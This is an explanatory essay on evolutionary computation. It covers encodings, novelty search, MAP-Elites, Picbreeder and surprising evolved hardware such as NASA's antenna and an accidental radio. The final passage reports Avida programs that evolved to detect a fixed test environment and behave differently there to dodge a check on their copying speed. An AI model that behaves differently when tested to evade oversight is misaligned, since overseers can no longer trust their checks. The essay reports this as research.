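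A table is very regular, which favours rules. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) noted that nearly all earlier comparisons had used regular problems or left the regularity unspecified. It tested an indirect encoding called HyperNEAT on problems of varying regularity.

HyperNEAT places the units of a neural network on grids. Its genotype is a small network of mathematical functions, which takes the coordinates of two units and returns the weight of the link between them. NEAT's operators evolve this small network. A sine function in the genotype produces repeating patterns of weights, and a bell curve produces symmetrical ones. One genotype with 9 nodes and 26 links specified a controller with 60 units and 800 links.

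In the simplest experiment, the evolving network had to match a target set of 81 weights. Clune and colleagues varied the share of target weights that had the same value from 0% to 100% in eleven levels, and set the rest at random. They compared HyperNEAT with a direct encoding, a fixed-size version of NEAT that evolves each weight separately. After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead wherever at least 60% of the weights were the same. After 1,000 generations, it was ahead only at 100%. The two tied at 90%, and the direct encoding was ahead at the other nine levels.

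In the 90% case, HyperNEAT had set every weight within a few generations to the value that was right for 90% of them. It then failed, over hundreds of generations, to make exceptions for the rest. The encoding could express some variations on a pattern, but these tended to affect whole regions of the grid, and it was hard to change one link without disturbing the others.

This test is a little unfair to HyperNEAT, because each weight could be corrected independently, which is rarely possible in real problems. In a harder experiment, the networks controlled a simulated robot with four legs and 12 joints, and the score depended on how far it travelled in six seconds. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues gave some joints a constant error of up to 2.5°. They ran each method 50 times at each level of irregularity.

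HyperNEAT's score could drop simply because a robot with faulty joints is harder to control, so the researchers also tried a hybrid that began with HyperNEAT and later switched to the direct encoding, which could then adjust each weight separately.

| Faulty joints | HyperNEAT against the two direct encodings | Hybrid's gain over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | better than both | 5% |
| 1 | better than both | 10% |
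| 4 | not significantly better than both | 27% |
| 8 | worse, significantly so against fixed-size NEAT | 64% |
| 12 | worse, significantly so against NEAT | 44% |

The hybrid beat both direct encodings at every level. Its gains over HyperNEAT were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints. The faults made the task harder for every method, but HyperNEAT also missed improvements that a different encoding could reach from the same starting point.

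On the robot without faults, all 50 of HyperNEAT's best gaits were regular, although the objective did not include coordination or grace. Usually all four legs moved together in a bound, and sometimes three moved together and one in opposition, rather like a gallop. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped and eventually fell over. Mutations also had larger effects under HyperNEAT, both good and bad. With HyperNEAT, 5.8% of mutated offspring scored more than 20 times as high as their parent, compared with 0.35% for fixed-size NEAT and 0.21% for NEAT.

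Even the order in which the experimenters listed the legs affected which gaits evolved. Clune and colleagues tried four orders, with 50 runs of each. Gaits that paired the front legs and the back legs appeared seven times, always in runs that listed the two front legs next to each other. In 23 of the 25 cases where one leg moved against the other three, that leg was the last in the list. The robot's body was the same in every run, and every order could express every gait.

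### Why simple designs turn up more often

HyperNEAT was built to favour regular designs. Many other encodings unintentionally favour simple designs, because more genotypes usually produce each simple design than each complicated one. Suppose a genotype has 100 bits and one design requires particular values for only ten of them. The other 90 bits can take any values, so one random genotype in 1,024 produces that design. A more complicated design that requires particular values for 40 bits appears about once in a trillion random genotypes.

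In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a general bound of this kind. It appears in Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, as

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

Here P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces the phenotype p. K(p) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of p, often based on how far a standard program can compress it. The constants a and b depend on the encoding but not on the phenotype. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum probability, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

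The bound only sets a maximum probability for each design, so simple designs can still be rare even though complicated ones can't be common. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) gives the main conditions for this bias. There must be many possible phenotypes and far more genotypes than phenotypes. The rule that turns genotypes into phenotypes must also be simple, because an arbitrarily complicated rule could make any design common. The wire doesn't meet these conditions, because exactly one string encodes each wire and every wire therefore has the same probability, 1/256. Neural networks do meet them, according to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), even if the genotype lists every weight, because a great many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Generic predictions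 of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the bound also works well for systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

Johnston and colleagues tested whether selection overrides these effects, using simulated tiles that stick together into flat shapes. The genotype described the tiles and which edges stick to which, and every shape made of 16 tiles got the same top score. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 have the two highest kinds of symmetry, which is just over one in a million, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, selection explains their size but not their symmetry. How often a shape took over a population closely followed how often random genotypes produced it.

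Nature seems to show the same pattern. In a database of 34,287 protein complexes, those with six subunits are far more symmetrical than the full range of possible arrangements. RNA strands 30 bases long can fold into about three million structures, of which a database of natural RNA contained 17,603. How often each of those structures appeared in the database correlated at 0.71 with how often it appeared among random sequences. This evidence is weaker than the tile simulation because nobody can hold fitness equal across living things, and symmetrical proteins may also work better. Johnston and colleagues accept that selection plays a part but think the main cause is the bias in what mutation produces.

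Artificial encodings can behave in the same way. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) found a bias towards simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures that a short program draws from a few numbers. This bias can be a problem for a designer who wants something intricate, because a population can settle on a fairly good simple design long before a better complicated one first appears, and selection can't favour a design that no mutation has yet produced.

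### Parents that contain the jump

A genotype can also carry instructions that affect what its offspring will look like. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (Meyerson, Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) gives an example with two parent programs that each output a string of zeros. Both programs contain an instruction to output all ones if a and b are both 1, and all zeros otherwise. One parent has a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has a = 0 and b = 1. Crossover takes each value from either parent at random, so a quarter of the children have both values set to 1 and output all ones, however long the string is. If the genotype were the string itself, crossing two strings of zeros could only give zeros, and mutation would have to flip every bit to produce all ones in one generation.

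Meyerson and colleagues call an encoding expressive if, for any two parent designs, any set of offspring designs with any probabilities, and any margin of error, there are two genotypes that produce those parents and whose children follow those probabilities to within that margin. They proved that programs and neural networks are expressive in this sense, and that plain bit strings are not.

In their construction for programs, the parents share a table of offspring designs and differ only in one binary number, which is all zeros in one parent and all ones in the other. Crossover therefore gives the child a random number. The table assigns each design a range of numbers, so the child's number determines its design. Ten bits give 1,024 equally likely numbers, so a design that should appear a quarter of the time gets about 256 of them. A similar construction works for mutation, though it needs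 a longer genotype.

The theorem shows that ordinary crossover can have any effect if the genotypes are right, so nobody has to invent a special crossover for each problem. But in these programs, the table already contains every offspring design in full. For example, the parents of the all-ones child had the all-ones string written into them. Meyerson and colleagues proved that suitable parents exist, but the proof gives no estimate of how long evolution would take to produce them. The genotypes are also generally much larger than the designs.

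They did measure speed on three artificial problems. In one, the score counted the bits that matched a target, and every bit of the target flipped as soon as the search reached it. A direct encoding had to change its whole string each time, which took time proportional to n log n for n bits. The program encoding had room for two strings and a switch between them. Once the two strings matched the two targets, one mutation to the switch was enough to follow each flip, however long the strings were.

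In another problem, the best string contained two hidden patterns, each half its length, and a search that had found one pattern got no credit for progress on the other. With 64 bits, the program encoding solved this in all 100 trials within two million evaluations, and the direct encoding never did. The theoretical times are roughly n³ for the program encoding and at least 2ⁿ for the direct encoding.

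These are huge improvements, but Meyerson and colleagues wrote the switch and the two slots into the encoding, for problems with exactly two targets. Evolution only had to fill in the values. In the tests with flipping targets, a switch of 100,000 bits controlled two strings of 16 bits, so only about one mutation in 3,000 touched either string. That protects what the search has learned but slows the initial learning. On the hand-written structure, they reply that useful structures are small, so trying every structure of that size would multiply the search time by only a constant factor. That factor can still be enormous, and trying every structure is the kind of exhaustive search that evolution was meant to avoid. They also note that genetic programming often finds meaningful structures in practice. That is more encouraging, but it doesn't show how quickly evolution would find a switch like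 theirs.

### When the encoding can express every program

Many programming languages can express any computation that a computer could carry out, given enough time and memory. If the genotype is a program in such a language, the search space contains every design that a program can print. That includes the 16 cm arm, wires with two arms, and the strategies with four rounds of memory that Axelrod's encoding left out. Offspring still can't leave the search space, but it no longer excludes any computable design.

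The number of possible programs becomes the obstacle. A language with 64 instructions has 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, programs that are 20 instructions long. Testing a billion per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, and a 20-instruction program is tiny. Evolution relies on similar designs having similar scores, but in ordinary programming languages, changing one instruction often makes the program useless, so the long waits at gaps and on flat scores return.

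Some programs never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling which ones, so an evaluator has to cut off each test after a set time. People also limit the length of the programs, as Koza and Poli's users do. Each limit excludes more designs. For example, a run that allows each program one second can't find a design that needs an hour to build itself.

The choice of language also matters, even though any of these languages can imitate any other. Suppose a good design needs a routine that takes ten instructions in one language but only one in another. If each language has 64 instructions, each instruction takes six bits to specify, so the second language saves 54 bits. A random program in that language is then about 2⁵⁴, or 18 million billion, times more likely to contain the routine at a given point. The advantage is smaller if other sequences of instructions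 do the same job. Even so, whoever picks the instructions has a large influence on what the search will find. AutoML-Zero, for example, evolves learning algorithms from mathematical operations that people chose.

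## How does the choice of objective limit what is found?

A search space can contain an excellent design that no run ever finds. To reach it, the search must pass through intermediate designs, called stepping stones, and selection acts only on their scores. Selection can't favour stepping stones that score no better than other designs, and it removes those that score worse. In the second case, researchers call the objective deceptive. The earlier 100-bit problem with a single winning string was an extreme case of the first failure, and the one with a trap was an extreme case of the second. Both failures also occur in evolved programs, robots and pictures, even when the score measures what people want.

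### Rewarding the simpler steps

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied the first failure in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for the energy to run their instructions. Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. Programs that correctly performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings ran faster, and so usually left more copies.

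The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, coordinated with other instructions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The reward doubled with each nand a function required, so performing one of the easiest functions made a program run twice as fast, and performing EQU made it run 32 times as fast.

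| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler eight | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first row. With one or two of the simpler rewards removed, the success rate was 34% rather than 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations tested. Evolution needed some simpler functions as steps toward EQU, but no particular one was essential.

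In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. A single mutation completed EQU, but nearly all the other parts were already in place.

Of the 111 steps from the ancestor to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Rechenberg and Schwefel's 1964 rule, which undid any change that made the device worse, would have undone this mutation.

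Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair answer about biology, but an engineer has to decide which intermediate steps to reward. The researchers could do this in Avida because they knew how many nands each function needed. Someone looking for an unknown design usually has no comparable information about the steps that lead to it.

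### Dead ends near the goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes an experiment in which intermediate rewards misled the search. NEAT evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and the score was higher the closer the robot was to the goal when time ran out. But the maze had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. A robot that drove into a dead end therefore scored better than one that had covered the first part of the correct route.

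Their alternative, novelty search, ignores closeness to the goal and rewards robots for ending up where few others have been. It works as follows:

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in the maze was its final position.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty as its average distance from those k neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour.
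4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Select parents by novelty, create offspring as usual, and repeat until a robot reaches the goal.

Suppose k is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, has a novelty of 2. A robot in an empty corner, with neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, has a novelty of 25, even if it is farther from the goal. As robots fill the dead ends, novelty there falls, and selection favours robots that go somewhere else.

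Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a baseline, they gave robots random scores.

| Basis for selection | Solved the easier maze | Solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the easier maze, it reached the goal but took about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 when selecting for novelty.

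Rewarding novelty also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk, though the benefit was smaller. Over 50 runs, the robots walked 4.0 metres on average when selection rewarded novelty and 2.9 metres when it rewarded distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward refining a solution once one has been found, so they suggest using an ordinary objective for the final tuning. Other researchers use both at once. For example, *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) adds a novelty score to the objective, which pushes the search out of dead ends while still rewarding performance.

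### Someone decides what counts as new

Novelty search still requires a person to decide which behaviours count as different. Comparing robots by their final position helped a lot in the maze because the task was to reach a particular position. If the researchers had recorded only the robot's average speed, selection would not have rewarded robots for reaching new parts of the maze.

Lehman and Stanley tried several other measures of behaviour on the harder maze. When they used the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can miss the one that could lead to a solution. With a coarse four-by-four grid over the maze, the program could distinguish only 16 final positions, but the search still found the goal, though it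 took about three times as long.

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) argue that treating two designs as the same saves effort if their descendants have similar prospects, but if their prospects differ, the search may neglect the more promising one. They also point out that to choose a measure, the user has to know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. Writing a score that rewards every step requires more knowledge than this.

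The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A robot could be novel just by driving to a different patch of empty ground outside, without learning anything about the maze.

The number of measurements seems to matter less than this kind of freedom. In the enclosed maze, recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one made no significant difference. But this result comes from one maze, and Mouret and Clune (2015) say in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search generally works badly when the space of behaviours is very large.

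Random noise causes a similar problem because it is always new. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal to reward novelty only when there is something to learn from it. This would exclude noise, but someone would have to decide how to measure learning.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune's method, MAP-Elites, keeps the objective but compares each design only with others of the same kind. Suppose a user wants fast robots and wants to see how speed varies with height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten bands each gives a grid of 100 cells. The program tests a batch of random robots, puts each one in the cell for its height and weight, and keeps only the fastest in each cell.

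The program then picks an occupied cell at random, copies the robot in it and mutates the copy, sometimes after crossover with another robot. It measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. Height and weight determine the new robot's cell, which may be far from the parent's. The new robot takes the cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise the program discards the new robot. The program repeats this process until time runs out, producing a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

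A tall, heavy robot can therefore survive even if it is much slower than the short, light ones, and some of its descendants may be short, light and very fast. Some AI agents that rewrite their own code keep archives of earlier versions for much the same reason.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The map's two features were the total cost of a network's links and how cleanly the network divided into separate modules. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found a better network and filled more of the map than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four of the best networks and found that the lines of descent often passed through many regions of the map. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo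 all the experiments.

The user's choice of features again limits the search. If a stepping stone differs from a better-scoring design only in a feature the user left out, the two fall in the same cell and the search discards the stepping stone. Adding more features soon becomes impractical, because six features with ten bands each give a million cells. Some cells may stay empty, either because no design has that combination of features or because the search fails to find one.

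### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more favourites, and NEAT produced the next 15 from those. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Each picture's genotype was a small network of mathematical functions that turned each point's coordinates into a brightness or colour, much like the network in HyperNEAT. The site had no overall objective, yet its users found pictures of butterflies, cars, faces and a skull.

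Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these pictures again. They kept the same encoding and algorithm but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, with 150 images per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations in Picbreeder | Links in the original network | Runs that matched it | Average links in matching networks |
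|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | – |

The users whose choices led to the skull had gone through about 1,100 images, at 15 per generation, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. The encoding could express a skull, since the target image was made with it.

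The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose these pictures because they liked them, but a score for resemblance to a skull gives a doughnut little credit. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate formula for comparing images would hinder the search more, because it would penalise those ancestors more heavily. They also checked that their own formula could guide a simple search. When they supplied the right network structure for the simplest pattern and left only its five weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

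The comparison still favors the search without a fixed target. Nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for a skull, and if they had never found one, the researchers would have picked another target. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Their experiment shows that a search without a fixed target can find things that a targeted search misses, but not that it will find what someone needs, such as a nozzle that produces more thrust.

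Picbreeder also relied on a lot of selection, all of it by people who liked symmetry and familiar shapes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds the site with AI models that can interpret images in place of the users. This makes it possible to study how much the human judges contributed.

### The same picture from a different network

Even when Woolley and Stanley's runs matched a target, the new networks were larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this is because scoring networks by resemblance to the target rewards small local repairs, each of which adds links. *On the benefits of divergent search for evolved representations* argues more generally that a design's current score doesn't reflect how easily evolution could improve it later, so selecting for that score doesn't favour well-organised designs.

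*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The researchers converted three Picbreeder networks, for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into a layered form that gradient descent could train. They then gave copies random weights and trained them to reproduce the same pictures, which the copies did almost perfectly.

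Every unit in these networks produces a value at each point of the picture, so its activity can be drawn as an image. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, irregular patches combined to form the skull, and symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

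Changing a single weight in the evolved networks could widen the skull's mouth, make the skull wink or swing the apple's stem to one side, while in the trained skull network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure "fractured", because it represents one regularity in several separate pieces, and "entangled", because it mixes features that should be independent. The difference remained when they trained networks with a more common type of unit, and when they changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones.

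This evidence is striking, but it covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the differences mainly by eye. An evolved network had produced each target picture, so a tidy network for it was certain to exist. Having a target was also not the only difference between the two methods. People chose the Picbreeder images, and those networks grew gradually, while the trained networks had a fixed size from the start.

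Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discoveries matters most. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, well before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited the symmetry. The main evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause is that Woolley and Stanley's networks also grew bloated when NEAT had a fixed target.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same hidden disorder, which may limit their creativity and their ability to learn. Their evidence here is scattered errors. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that its internal structure was better or that more training had hidden the problem.

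A search with a fixed target can still produce a well-organised network. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find such networks for such pictures, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

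## When evolved designs surprised their makers, where did the surprise come from?

People can define a search space completely and still not know what is in it, so a run may return a design that nobody had thought of. Surprises can also come from the evaluator. When it is a physical device, selection can use properties that the encoding doesn't describe. And when the score doesn't match what people want, a run can produce a useless design that scores very well.

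### A bent wire in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite had one antenna on top and another underneath. Each antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across, weigh less than 165 grams, receive at 7.2 GHz and transmit at 8.47 GHz. Its gain, a measure of how strongly it radiates in a given direction, also had to reach a minimum at every angle between 40° and 80° from the vertical.

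A laboratory at New Mexico State University used conventional methods to design a helical antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003) describes how Lohn, Linden and colleagues independently evolved an alternative.

The genotype was a small program that built one arm of the antenna. One command added a straight piece of wire with a given length and thickness, and three others rotated the building direction around the x, y or z axis. The program was a tree, and the wire branched wherever the tree did. The system then added three copies of the arm, rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. Mutation could therefore change the shape of the arms but not their number or symmetry.

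A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform. The score, which the search tried to lower, was a product of three parts:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first part rises when the antenna reflects more of the signal back down the line. The second adds a penalty for each direction in which the gain falls short of a target, and the third adds a fixed penalty for each direction in which the gain is below the required minimum. The program simulated each design several times, with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and used the worst result, so a design that worked only if built perfectly would score badly.

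The best branching antenna was an irregular tangle of wire. Lohn and colleagues report that it met the mission's requirements and that expert designers would probably not have produced such a shape. Its program used up to a dozen turning commands in a row where two would have been enough. The team also tried a simpler encoding, which listed the coordinates of each joint in an unbranched arm. Hornby, Lohn and Linden reported in a 2011 journal article that the best antenna from each encoding outperformed the helix.

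NASA then moved the satellites to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work at angles closer to the vertical. The evolved antenna couldn't, because four symmetrical arms leave a blind spot directly overhead. Mutation couldn't fix this, because every program in the encoding produced four identical arms, so the engineers rewrote the encoding to build a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build precisely, and revised the objective. In less than a month they had a new antenna, which went into space on 22 March 2006. Linden, Hornby and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

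In tests on a model of the satellite, two helical antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one helical and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. But the two teams had slightly different goals. The mission's managers had also issued a "desired" specification, with higher gain near the horizon, and the contractor designed the helix to meet it. The figures therefore don't show how well an engineer would have done with the algorithm's objective.

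Jason Lohn told SpaceNews, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have." The engineers had also chosen a wire antenna, the number of arms and the short wire that feeds them. The winning shape relied on familiar physics, but it surprised people because nobody can tell from a list of lengths and angles how the resulting wire will radiate.

Some surprises reveal a mistaken assumption about what the search space contains. In an experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, Antoine Cully's team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

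Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots that drive towards a light. The genotype set the strengths of the connections between two light sensors and two wheels. Watson and Ficici expected a well-known solution that steers smoothly towards the light, but many of the evolved robots reached it by spinning. A very large part of the search space produces spinning, while smooth steering requires a delicate balance between the connections. Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with small differences between robots. The researchers had written the encoding themselves, but they knew only one small region of the space it defined.

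### A circuit that used more than its wiring

The antenna's simulator contained only the physics its programmers had put in. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment at the University of Sussex that tested every design on a real chip instead of in a simulator.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can rewire. It had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell applies a simple logic function to signals from its neighbours and can pass signals on to them. The genotype had 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell, which set each cell's function and connections. Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output before the run.

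The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. The waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, on the order of 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to pass through a cell. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

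To score a circuit, the evaluator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed because they gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also had to adjust the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output earned nothing, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

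The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 650, its output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone. The output then went through a long series of strange waveforms. At generation 3,500, it looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Each test took five seconds, and the full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

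Those waveforms would have seemed absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages so strongly that its output normally goes straight to fully on or fully off. Designers follow rules that keep it in those two states, such as using a clock to control any loop that returns a signal to its starting point. Thompson imposed no such rules. His circuit contained many uncontrolled loops, and selection could favour any voltage pattern that raised the score.

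To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each change only if the circuit worked as well as before. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of them could not affect the output through any path of connections. In one case, other signals passed straight through the cell, but nothing used the result of its own logic function. Fixing that result still badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

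Later measurements showed the even stranger result that the circuit was completely inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest that the timing may have relied on parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended ability of a circuit's parts to store charge.

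The genotype's 1,800 bits set functions and connections but did not describe capacitance or the power supply. The physical chip supplied everything else, much as the steam and water did in Schwefel's experiment, where the genotype was only a list of diameters. If Thompson had scored the circuits in an ordinary digital simulation, these effects would not have existed, and selection could not have used them.

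### The radio that was meant to be an oscillator

Bird and Layzell describe a similar experiment that used ten transistors. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect the transistors through a grid of electronic switches, and the genotype determined which switches were closed. Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that researchers who use commercial chips can't choose the basic components, and their test equipment can reach only a small part of the chip.

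The aim was to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Conventional oscillators use a capacitor for timing, and Layzell wanted to do without one. The evaluator took 20 measurements of the output over two milliseconds. If the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when f is 25 kHz. At or below 60 Hz, the score equals a.

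The first term therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so selection would otherwise have had nothing to act on in the early generations. It rewarded an intermediate step, as the rewards for simpler logic functions did in Avida.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them, not oscillating. Over two milliseconds, those waves were steady enough to earn a good score.

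Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. The input was so sensitive that the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the circuit. The encoding represented the switches and tracks only as connections between transistors, although physically they were also components.

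Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell found that they could restart one of these with the iron off by reloading the design, but only if they set the switches in the original order. The circuit apparently needed some initial condition, perhaps an electric charge, that only this order produced.

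Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that acquired a sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask placed electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew along the paths of the strongest current and dissolved when the current stopped. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day, the threads formed a network that could distinguish a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. Pask had not specified a microphone, and the device, unlike the radio, had no genotype.

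### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced this result. Whoever programs a simulation has to specify how the environment affects each component, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant because including everything would take too much computation. Someone simulating ten transistors would have no reason to include the computers on the other side of the room. Even the successful oscillators were hard to simulate. Bird and Layzell describe a simulated version that failed to oscillate even though it included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit.

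The argument is convincing for the radio, since a simulation without radio waves can't produce one. But another of their examples shows that the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than anything special about physical circuits. One evolved circuit worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it used the instrument as a path to zero volts. The circuit also worked in simulation when the researchers added a resistance to represent the oscilloscope. Evolution could have found this trick in a simulation if someone had thought to include the oscilloscope.

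Bird and Layzell conclude that only physical systems can ever construct new sensors as nature does. A case in Lehman and colleagues' collection makes this harder to accept. Charles Ofria was studying how the self-copying programs in Avida cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system therefore tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

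Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. He then randomised the inputs, but programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

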